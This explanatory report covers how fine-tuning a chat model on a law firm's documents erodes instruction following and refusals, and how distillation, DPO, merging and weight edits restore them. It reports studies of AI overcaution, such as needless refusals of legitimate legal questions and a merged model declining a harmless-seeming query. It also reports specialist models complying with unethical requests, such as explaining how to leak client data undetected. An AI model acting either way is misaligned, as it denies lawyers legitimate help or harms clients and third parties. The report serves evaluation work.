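Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, so the reward can't show where the answer went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines that scored each token separately, a student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, while the wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

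Feedback on every token also saves computing time. In one mathematics experiment, the teacher had taken 70 steps of reinforcement learning to train, and distillation brought the student to the same level in fewer than 10.

The teacher's probabilities are useful only where its behavior is worth copying. The teacher here, the firm's original chat model, was not trained on the case files, so distilling from its answers to questions about them could reward guesses and penalize correct names. Distillation should therefore use general requests.

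### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. The team started from the post-trained Qwen3-8B. They tested its knowledge with questions about the documents, and its chat behavior with IFEval. For replay data, they took requests from Tulu 3, a broad public chat collection, and had Qwen3-8B answer them. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat behavior less well.

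The team then trained the model on different mixes of documents and chat data. The model learned more about the company when the share of documents was larger. It kept most of its instruction following when at least 30 percent of the mix was chat data, but no mix kept all of it, and even pure chat data lowered the IFEval score. During each run the score fell, leveled off, and then recovered slightly as the learning rate declined. With low-rank training, the model learned less about the documents and still lost chat behavior.

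To repair the model trained on 70 percent documents and 30 percent chat data, the team distilled the original Qwen3-8B into it. The requests came from Tulu 3 and were unrelated to the documents. Each batch had 64 requests, with four answers to each.

| Stage | Internal questions, percent | IFEval, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
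| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70% model after distillation | 41 | 83 |

Adding chat data to the documents lowered the knowledge score by 7 points but kept the IFEval score 34 points higher than training on documents alone. Distillation then recovered 4 of the 6 points still missing. It also raised the score on internal questions by 5 points, although this stage included no documents. The model had presumably already learned those facts and became better at using them in answers. Harmon and colleagues' code models similarly retained knowledge that was hard to elicit.

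A side experiment shows why the team didn't just train on more saved answers. The team had Qwen3-32B answer the Tulu 3 requests, then trained it on those answers. In theory this should change nothing, but IFEval scores fell at every practical learning rate. This is probably because any finite batch differs slightly from the model's usual output, so each step shifts the weights a little and the model gradually drifts from the one that wrote the saved answers. In distillation, the answers always come from the current model and the teacher stays fixed, so training can correct this drift.

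The experiment covers one model of 8 billion weights and one company's documents, and outsiders can't check the internal questions. If the IFEval score counts whole prompts, its standard error is about 1.6 points, so the remaining gap to the original could be due to chance, and the size of the 4-point recovery is uncertain. The post also reports no tests of refusals, search commands or long conversations. Most important for the law firm, the team distilled only the mildly damaged model. The results don't show whether distillation could have restored the model that had fallen to 45, or whether averaging the weights would have worked as well.

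### Replications and failures in 2026

Distillation from an earlier version of the same model has become common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open model, use it to recover abilities that fade between stages of reinforcement learning. In *Pailitao-MMSearch*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an Alibaba shopping model that was further pretrained on product data and then distilled from the original model. They report that the distillation restored instruction following. The sales figures from the model's use on the shopping site Taobao reflect the whole system, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the distillation.

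*OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar repair for a recommendation model, using 200,000 general questions and the original Qwen3 as the teacher. The developers randomly gave each question an instruction to think, an instruction not to think, or no instruction. A firm whose original model lets users switch reasoning on and off could do the same to keep the switch working. The model also had new tokens that stood for products. The developers let it produce these tokens during distillation so that training could correct it when they appeared in ordinary answers.

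The clearest partial replication is *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). One stage of its post-training had improved knowledge, code and reasoning but lowered six other test scores. Distillation from the version before that stage recovered 81 percent of the loss. It used roughly 30,000 requests, all mathematics or multiple-choice questions, yet the model recovered 74 to 99 percent of its lost ability to copy answers out of a passage. So the requests needn't cover every damaged skill. But distillation also changed behavior that didn't need repair. The damage here came from post-training, and damage from raw documents may be harder to undo.

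*Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports both a success and a failure. The method used two teachers, the original model for general requests and the specialized model for domain requests, so that restoring general capability would not erase the domain specialization.

| IFEval score, percent | Role-play model | Medical model |
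|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| After specialization | 67.7 | 49.0 |
| After standard two-teacher distillation | 79.7 | 48.1 |

The role-play model recovered most of its instruction following, but the medical model recovered none. Three other methods also left the medical model with an IFEval score between 48 and 50. The medical model was based on Qwen3-8B, as in the Thinking Machines experiment, and started the repair with almost the same IFEval score as the model trained only on company documents. Distillation may therefore work much better for mild damage than for severe damage, although the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

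The researchers think part of the problem was that the updates for general ability and for the specialty mostly pulled the weights in opposing directions, so averaging them canceled some of the repair. The researchers switched to three steps of general repair followed by one step of domain training, and concentrated on the answers where student and teacher disagreed most. The role-play model's average on general tests rose to 49.1, compared with 43.8 for the standard method and 53.4 for the original model. Its role-play score also rose, and the researchers report better general recovery for the medical model.

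*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports two runs in which reducing the estimated divergence did not guarantee better instruction following. The estimate used only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. The firm should therefore decide when to stop by testing word limits and searches directly.

### Thomson's preference tuning

Chen, Parker and colleagues on the Thomson team found that plain instruction tuning could quickly degrade general ability, even when the examples covered many subjects and included general replay data. Instead of running a separate instruction-tuning stage, they added instruction-style data to continued pretraining. After merging, they used DPO, which they found much less likely to cause forgetting.

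Part of their preference data was meant to restore abilities that the earlier stages had weakened. They took public requests in mathematics, science, safety, instruction following and several languages, and built these rehearsal pairs as follows:

1. Several open models each answer the request.
2. A judge model from a different family compares the answers two at a time, using criteria for the subject and a reference answer.
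3. The answer with the most wins becomes the preferred one.
4. The rejected answer is the runner-up, or the answer of the model in training if that one ranked third or lower.

The last step makes some pairs on-policy, since they target mistakes that the model really makes.

The team also changed the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w),\qquad h(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

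Here y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, and h is the average change in a token's log-probability since the start of this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap between the two answers' h values counts. With β at 5, the first term is about 0.31 if h is 0.1 for the better answer and −0.1 for the worse one. It is also about 0.31 if the values are −0.1 and −0.3, because the gap is the same, even though the better answer has become less likely. The second term, an ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the better answer, discourages that drop. The team gave it a high weight α for answers with fixed facts or formats, and little or no weight where many answers would be acceptable, as with style or refusals.

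This stage raised the team's general scores by 9.1 percent for multilingual tasks and 5.1 percent for reasoning, but lowered them by 2.9 percent for coding and 3.3 percent for writing. In the professional domains, summarization improved by 5.6 percent. The data also included pairs built from legal and other professional documents, so these changes can't be attributed to the rehearsal pairs alone.

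The proportions mattered too. An automated search found a much better mix than the one the team had chosen by hand. But the best mix for the small model would have done worse on the large model than the hand-made one, so the law firm shouldn't choose its proportions by testing on a smaller model than the one it plans to use.

Preference tuning can make a model better than the original, because other models can supply the preferred answers. Distillation mostly makes the student more like its teacher and seldom makes it better than the teacher, which is partly why the Thomson team avoided using it on a large scale. This drawback is minor for the law firm, which only wants its assistant to behave as well as before. Preference tuning would require the firm to assemble several models and a reliable judge.

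### When retraining helps after a merge

Merging should usually come first. Chen, Parker and colleagues note that retraining on general data takes more compute the more a model has forgotten, while merging takes almost the same amount regardless. They then used preference tuning, partly to fix what merging had not.

*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) compares the two repairs separately and together. The team, at the telecommunications company Orange, used instruction tuning to teach Qwen3 chat models Wolof, a language of Senegal. It had only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text, too few for useful continued pretraining. To repair the models' conversational behavior, it used DPO on about 234,000 public preference pairs, almost all in English and none in Wolof. This took one to eight days on one or two processors, depending on model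 size.

The table shows the average over all skills and then the score for instruction following. A random answer scores 0, and a perfect answer scores 1.

| Stage | 14 billion weights | 8 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.32 / 0.67 | 0.29 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.59 |
| Wolof instruction tuning | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Then merging | 0.47 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.54 | −1.53 / 0.14 |
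| Then DPO instead | 0.42 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.49 |
| Then DPO and merging | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.57 | −1.52 / 0.16 |

For the largest model, merging produced nearly all the improvement, and DPO added almost nothing. For the 8-billion-weight model, the two methods worked about equally well alone and slightly better together. Merging ruined the 4-billion-weight model, so DPO alone worked best there. Lecorvé and colleagues tuned their settings only on the 8-billion-weight model, which may explain some of these differences. They also merged after DPO, so the experiment doesn't directly test retraining a model that has already been merged.

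Neither repair restored tool-use performance. The largest model's score for calling other software fell from 0.70 to 0.35 during instruction tuning and never rose above 0.39 afterward. The adapted models often called tools when a request needed none. This may come from the training data, because the team kept only public examples in which the assistant used at least one tool. If the law firm retrains its model on search commands, it should include many requests that need no search.

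Retraining after a merge is most useful when it lets the firm keep more of what the model learned from the files. In the invented example of averaging, raising the merge coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6 lifted the score on questions about the files from 33 to 38 percent but weakened chat behavior too much. The firm could take the 0.6 merge and distill the original chat model into it on general requests, including some with word limits, some that call for a search and some it should refuse. If chat behavior recovered to the level of the 0.4 merge and the file score stayed at 38 percent, the firm would gain 5 points with perhaps a day of computing. If the file score fell back to 33 percent, the firm should keep the simpler 0.4 merge, which needs no retraining.

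## Testing for lost safety behavior and restoring it

After merging or retraining, the law firm's model may obey word limits and search correctly but still have lost some of its refusals. IFEval doesn't measure refusals, and a general safety test can miss the loss too. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Cheng and colleagues' legal version of the Llama 2 chat model. The model refused all 100 harmful requests in a general test but gave unsafe answers to 17 percent of 201 harmful requests about law.

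The firm needs separate tests for four kinds of behavior:

- Refusing harmful requests: the assistant should decline to backdate a contract.
- Answering legitimate questions that sound alarming: it should help a lawyer who asks how an expert could prove that a contract was backdated.
- Avoiding toxic text: it shouldn't demean people, even when a case concerns abuse.
- Admitting uncertainty: it should ask which state's law applies before saying how long a client has to sue.

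A single score can't cover all four, because a model that refused every request would do perfectly on the harmful ones.

### Why harmless documents can weaken refusals

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. It also cites later research suggesting that a little fine-tuning is enough because safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. If training on documents makes an opening such as "I can't help with that" less likely, the rest of the refusal probably becomes less likely too.

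Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that the training examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, did the most harm to safety behavior. They drove models back toward their pretrained behavior, while examples with moderate gradients taught the task with little loss of safety. Leaving out the high-gradient examples preserved more of the safety behavior. The law firm may not want to do this, because the documents with the largest gradients are probably the least familiar to the model and may contain the knowledge the firm wants to add.

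These studies fine-tuned models on example tasks. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) tested continued pretraining itself by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. One of their tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models often answer fluently but falsely.

| Measure | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
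|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Toxic output, English prompts, percent | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Toxic output, Chinese prompts, percent | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |

The training removed about four-fifths of the chat model's advantage in truthfulness over the base model. MMLU scores rose by 2.5 points, so a team that tested only knowledge would have missed this loss.

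Toxicity rose mainly on Chinese prompts. In a separate test, the original chat model answered 99 percent of Chinese prompts in English, while the adapted one answered 84 percent in Chinese, so comparing their toxicity scores partly means comparing English answers with Chinese ones. A firm that trains and works in English should expect a smaller change. It should still test for toxicity, because depositions and evidence can quote abusive language at length.

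Li and Lee also tried to protect the model by training only some of its layers or modules, but toxicity on Chinese prompts still reached 3 to 7 percent. Low-rank training at the same learning rate kept toxicity at 0.8 percent, but the model answered mostly in English. When low-rank training used ten times that learning rate, the model answered mostly in Chinese and its toxicity reached 8 percent. The Thomson team's milder training involved the same trade-off.

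### Refusals in specialist models

How much safety a model loses varies widely. Paramkusham trained three small chat models, with 1 to 2.6 billion weights, on questions and answers about health, law or finance. For the two models that had safety training to lose, the share of 200 harmful requests they answered rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest average increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma 2 after health training. Adding misleading statements to the training data did not make the results consistently worse. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary low-rank training on medical exam questions did more harm, leaving a model that refused only 62 to 67 percent of harmful prompts. Both studies used low-rank training, so a mild method like this does not guarantee a small loss.

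General safety tests mostly cover crimes and abuse that any assistant should refuse to help with. Professional misconduct can be harder to recognize. For *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected 2,635 requests that violate American professional codes for lawyers and doctors or the code of the CFA Institute for financial analysts. The legal set has 887 requests. They kept a request only if three experts agreed that it broke a rule. They gave the requests to 19 models, and two AI judges rated each answer from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

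Several legal and financial models were among the least safe, including an earlier SaulLM with 7 billion weights. Legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's problem and offered a workaround. Asked how to leak a client's information to the press undetected, a Chinese legal model suggested ways to avoid being identified. Hui and colleagues did not test the models from which the specialists were built, so their results don't show whether domain training made the specialists less safe. Some of them may never have had much safety training.

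*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions. Medical training did not significantly improve overall safety. Across all 72 models in the study, instructions that sounded plausible, such as changing the settings on a medical device, were harder to refuse than openly destructive ones. The law firm's test should therefore include plausible requests, such as leaving an awkward email out of the documents due to the other side, as well as openly harmful ones, such as forging a signature.

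### Needless refusals and false confidence

To test for needless refusals, Nakao and Takemoto had a language model rewrite each harmful instruction as a harmless one with a similar length and structure. The law firm could do the same, turning "Draft a letter that hides the leak from the buyer" into "Draft a letter that tells the buyer about the leak." The model being tested should refuse only the first. If it refuses both, it is probably reacting to the subject rather than the intent. The firm should also collect real questions from its criminal and fraud lawyers, whose ordinary work sounds alarming out of context.

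There is less evidence about false confidence. On TruthfulQA, Paramkusham's Gemma 2 model lost 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on health or finance, while Llama 3.2 gained about 2 points after training on law or finance. But TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, so it is a poor test of false confidence in legal advice.

Chen and colleagues on the Thomson team use a more relevant test. They give the model a legal question that lacks a necessary fact, such as the jurisdiction or a party's status, and check whether it points out the gap instead of answering confidently. The firm could build its own version by deleting one decisive fact from each of 200 real questions. It should also test the original chat model, because the false confidence may predate domain training. Paramkusham cites research in which general-purpose models hallucinated in 58 to 88 percent of answers to verifiable questions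 about US case law. Domain training could hide the problem, since AI judges began to prefer Doll and colleagues' adapted models before those models had gained most of their knowledge.

### Scoring refusals correctly

The easiest way to count refusals is to have a program search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". The first version of Paramkusham's program recognized only straight apostrophes, but Llama 3.2 often used curly ones. The program therefore counted many of the model's refusals as unsafe answers. This inflated the model's unsafe-answer rate several-fold and made it seem to have lost safety behavior that it had mostly kept.

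Even with the apostrophes fixed, training changes a model's style, which can change how it words a refusal. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses an AI judge from a different model family for this reason. Its design, with 420 harmful prompts, 350 harmless ones and five separate training runs, is a good starting point for a release test. The law firm can afford only one full run, so it can't tell how much its safety scores would vary if it trained again. It can at least have two lawyers read a sample of the answers and check the judge's decisions.

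### Combining the domain and chat deltas

A specialist model built from a base model may not have learned to refuse requests, so the firm has to add that behavior. Adding the chat delta achieved this in Huang and colleagues' experiments. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) tests this approach on medical and financial versions of the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion weights. Its method, MergeAlign, adds the chat delta to the specialist model at a coefficient of 1.

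The table shows the average score on five tests in each field and the percentage of safe answers to 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

| Model | Medicine: knowledge and skills | Medicine: safe answers | Finance: knowledge and skills | Finance: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist model | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Meta's chat model | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
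| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |
| SLERP of specialist and chat models | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| Specialist model after DPO | 59.5 | 39.6 | 70.4 | 35.1 |

MergeAlign made both specialists almost as safe as Meta's chat model and barely changed their average scores. DPO did far worse, but it was at a disadvantage because it used low-rank training on only 7,000 preference pairs, whereas the chat delta contains all of Meta's post-training. Coefficients below 1 for the domain and chat deltas gave worse results in this study, which supports starting at 1.

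#### What the merge lost

The averages hide losses on individual tasks. The financial model's score fell from 74.4 to 67.6 on answering questions about financial reports when the questions depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and from 63.6 to 58.2 on picking out names in financial text. Its score for judging the sentiment of financial news rose from 65.6 to 74.3, which almost offset those losses in the average. A law firm that needs a model to extract the parties' names from contracts should test that task separately.

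The method also failed on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, which became both less safe and worse at mathematics, though it made a Qwen2.5 code model safer with little loss of programming ability. Wang had found that Qwen's code and mathematics models were both far from the original base weights, so distance alone doesn't predict whether the delta will work.

The researchers did not test for needless refusals, and one of their examples suggests they should have. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the specialist model listed several methods, while the merged model advised against it because people could fall. A lawyer preparing a case about a fall might ask almost the same question and need the answer.

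### Repairs aimed at safety alone

If merging doesn't restore enough refusals, the next step is to train on safety data, but the choice of data matters. Paramkusham mixed preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, into the domain training. On average, this raised the share of harmful requests that the safety-trained models answered by 9.6 points. In the MergeAlign study, DPO on the same collection cut the financial model's safe answers from 53 to 35 percent. The collection rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness, which may be why it is a poor source of refusals.

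Replay worked better in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which compared several continual learning methods on mathematics, sentiment and code tasks. A method that replays a model's own stored outputs gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that a model's own answers protect its behavior better than answers written by others do. The law firm should therefore have the original chat model answer a set of harmful requests, check that it refused them properly, and train on those refusals.

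*PolicyAlign* (2026) describes using written safety policies as another source of training signal. Applied to a Qwen2.5 chat model, the method produced the least harmful answers of those compared on two legal safety tests. It also avoided the loss of legal ability that ordinary instruction tuning caused. A firm could try this with its own rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

#### Editing the weights without training

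Chhabra and colleagues restore refusals with a small edit to the adapted model's weights:

1. They run harmful and harmless requests through the original chat model and average its internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, r, is called the refusal direction.
2. They run harmful prompts through the adapted model and find the small set of directions that accounts for most of one layer's output. The matrix Π keeps only the part of an output that lies in those directions.
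3. They edit the layer's weights so that its output h changes as follows:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The product in parentheses should be large for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones. If it is 4 for a request to forge a signature and 0.2 for a request to summarize a lease, the edit pushes the model toward refusal 20 times as hard on the forgery request.

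The edit cut the Llama legal model's unsafe answers about law from 17.0 to 6.5 percent. A financial version of Gemma 2 improved most, from 71.8 to 7.0 percent, while the financial Llama model went from 8.5 to 7.0 percent. The legal model's accuracy fell from 65.2 to 63.0 percent on questions about hearsay and rose by 1 point on a trademark task. These figures compare the adapted models before and after the edit, so they don't show how much safety the domain training had removed.

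Chhabra and colleagues also compared how much six repairs increased needless refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions. Their own method raised them by an average of 0.2 points. Activation Addition, an earlier method based on the refusal direction, raised them by 94 points, making the models almost useless. The other four raised them by between 7.5 and 62 points. The instructions were general, so even the best result doesn't show that the legal model would still answer a lawyer's questions about fraud.

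### Thomson's safety scores

Chen and colleagues tested the Thomson models with 11,167 prompts covering misleading, privacy-sensitive and unsafe requests, many of them disguised to get around refusals. A higher score means a safer model.

| Model | Alibaba's version | After value realignment | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Small | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |

The large model lost 17.1 points on a test of disguised requests when the team adjusted its political values, before the continued pretraining began. The finished model had recovered 14.6 of those points. A team that relied only on another safety test, run with reasoning switched off, would have missed this large weakness, because refusals of unsafe requests on that test fell by only 0.8 points after realignment.

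These scores can't show what continued pretraining did to safety. Between the last two columns, the team trained the model on documents, averaged its weights with those of the realigned version, applied preference tuning that included safety requests, and used reinforcement learning with some rewards based on a written constitution. The documents could have lowered the score considerably before later stages raised it again. Averaging probably doesn't explain any such recovery, because the realigned model scored only 78.8. To isolate the effect, the team would have to test the model immediately before and after the continued pretraining, or put a second model through every stage except the document training.

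### A release test for the law firm

As with the merge coefficient, the firm should set its limits in advance. It should then run the original chat model and the adapted one under the same conditions, with the system prompt and document search the lawyers will use. For the questions about the files, it should switch the search off so the score measures what the model learned in training.

All scores in this table are invented and given in percent, and the limits are examples.

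| Test | Items | Original | Adapted | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the files answered correctly | 300 | 12 | 33 | At least 30 | Pass |
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 541 | 80 | 78 | Loss of 3 points | Pass |
| First-turn instruction still obeyed in the sixth turn | 200 | 85 | 70 | Loss of 5 points | Fail |
| Harmful requests refused | 400 | 96 | 91 | Loss of 2 points | Fail |
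| Legitimate legal questions refused | 400 | 3 | 4 | Rise of 2 points | Pass |
| Toxic answers | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Rise of 0.5 points | Pass |
| Missing facts noticed | 200 | 70 | 55 | Loss of 5 points | Fail |

The adapted model fails three tests, but lawyers trying it for an afternoon might well approve it because it has more knowledge of the files than the original and nearly matches it on IFEval.

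#### Reading the refusal score

In this example, refusals fell from 384 to 364 of 400 prompts, a drop of 5 points. If the firm treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95 percent interval is

$$0.05\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.96\times0.04}{400}+\frac{0.91\times0.09}{400}}\approx0.05\pm0.034$$

or about 1.6 to 8.4 points. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be just within the firm's limit of 2 points or far above it.

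As with merged models, counting the prompts on which the two models differed gives a narrower interval. If the adapted model answered 26 prompts that the original refused, and refused 6 that the original answered, the interval is about 2.3 to 7.7 points, all of it above the limit.

A pass is harder to establish. If both models refused 96 percent of 400 prompts, the confidence interval for the difference in their refusal rates, treating the samples as independent, would extend 2.7 points either way, so the test couldn't rule out a loss greater than 2 points. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 3,000 prompts.

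The firm should also count refusals of general and legal requests separately. Suppose half of the 400 prompts were general, and refusals fell from 195 to 194 on those but from 189 to 170 on the legal ones. Nearly all the lost refusals would then be on legal requests, and more training on general refusals might not restore them.

#### Choosing a repair

The table lists the repairs to try for each failed test. A firm that trained the base model can adjust the chat delta, and a firm that trained the chat model can adjust the merge coefficient.

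| Failed test | Repairs to try, in order |
|---|---|
| Questions about the files | Raise the merge coefficient or train longer; use retrieval for facts the model still misses |
| IFEval | Restore the chat delta to full strength or lower the merge coefficient; then distill from the original chat model |
| Long conversations | The same repairs, with multi-turn requests in the distillation |
| Harmful requests | Restore the full chat delta or lower the merge coefficient; then train on the original model's own refusals, including legal ones |
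| Legitimate questions refused | Weaken any refusal repair; then use preference pairs in which the better answer helps the lawyer |
| Toxic answers | Lower the merge coefficient; if that fails, filter abusive passages from the files and retrain |
| Missing facts | Use preference pairs in which the better answer asks for the missing fact |

In the invented example, the model failed on long conversations and harmful requests, and the original chat model did much better on both. If the firm trained the chat model, it should lower the merge coefficient first, because this takes minutes and may fix both failures. If the score on the files then drops below 30, the firm should return to the earlier merge and distill the original model into it. The distillation can include harmful legal requests, since the original model can refuse these without knowing the case files. The firm will probably need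 separate preference pairs for the missing-facts test, because the original model noticed only 70 percent of the gaps.

After each repair, the firm should rerun every test, including the ones the model had already passed. It should also keep a final set of prompts that it hasn't used to choose a repair. If no version stays within the safety limits, the firm should release the unchanged chat model with retrieval and keep the adapted one for further work.
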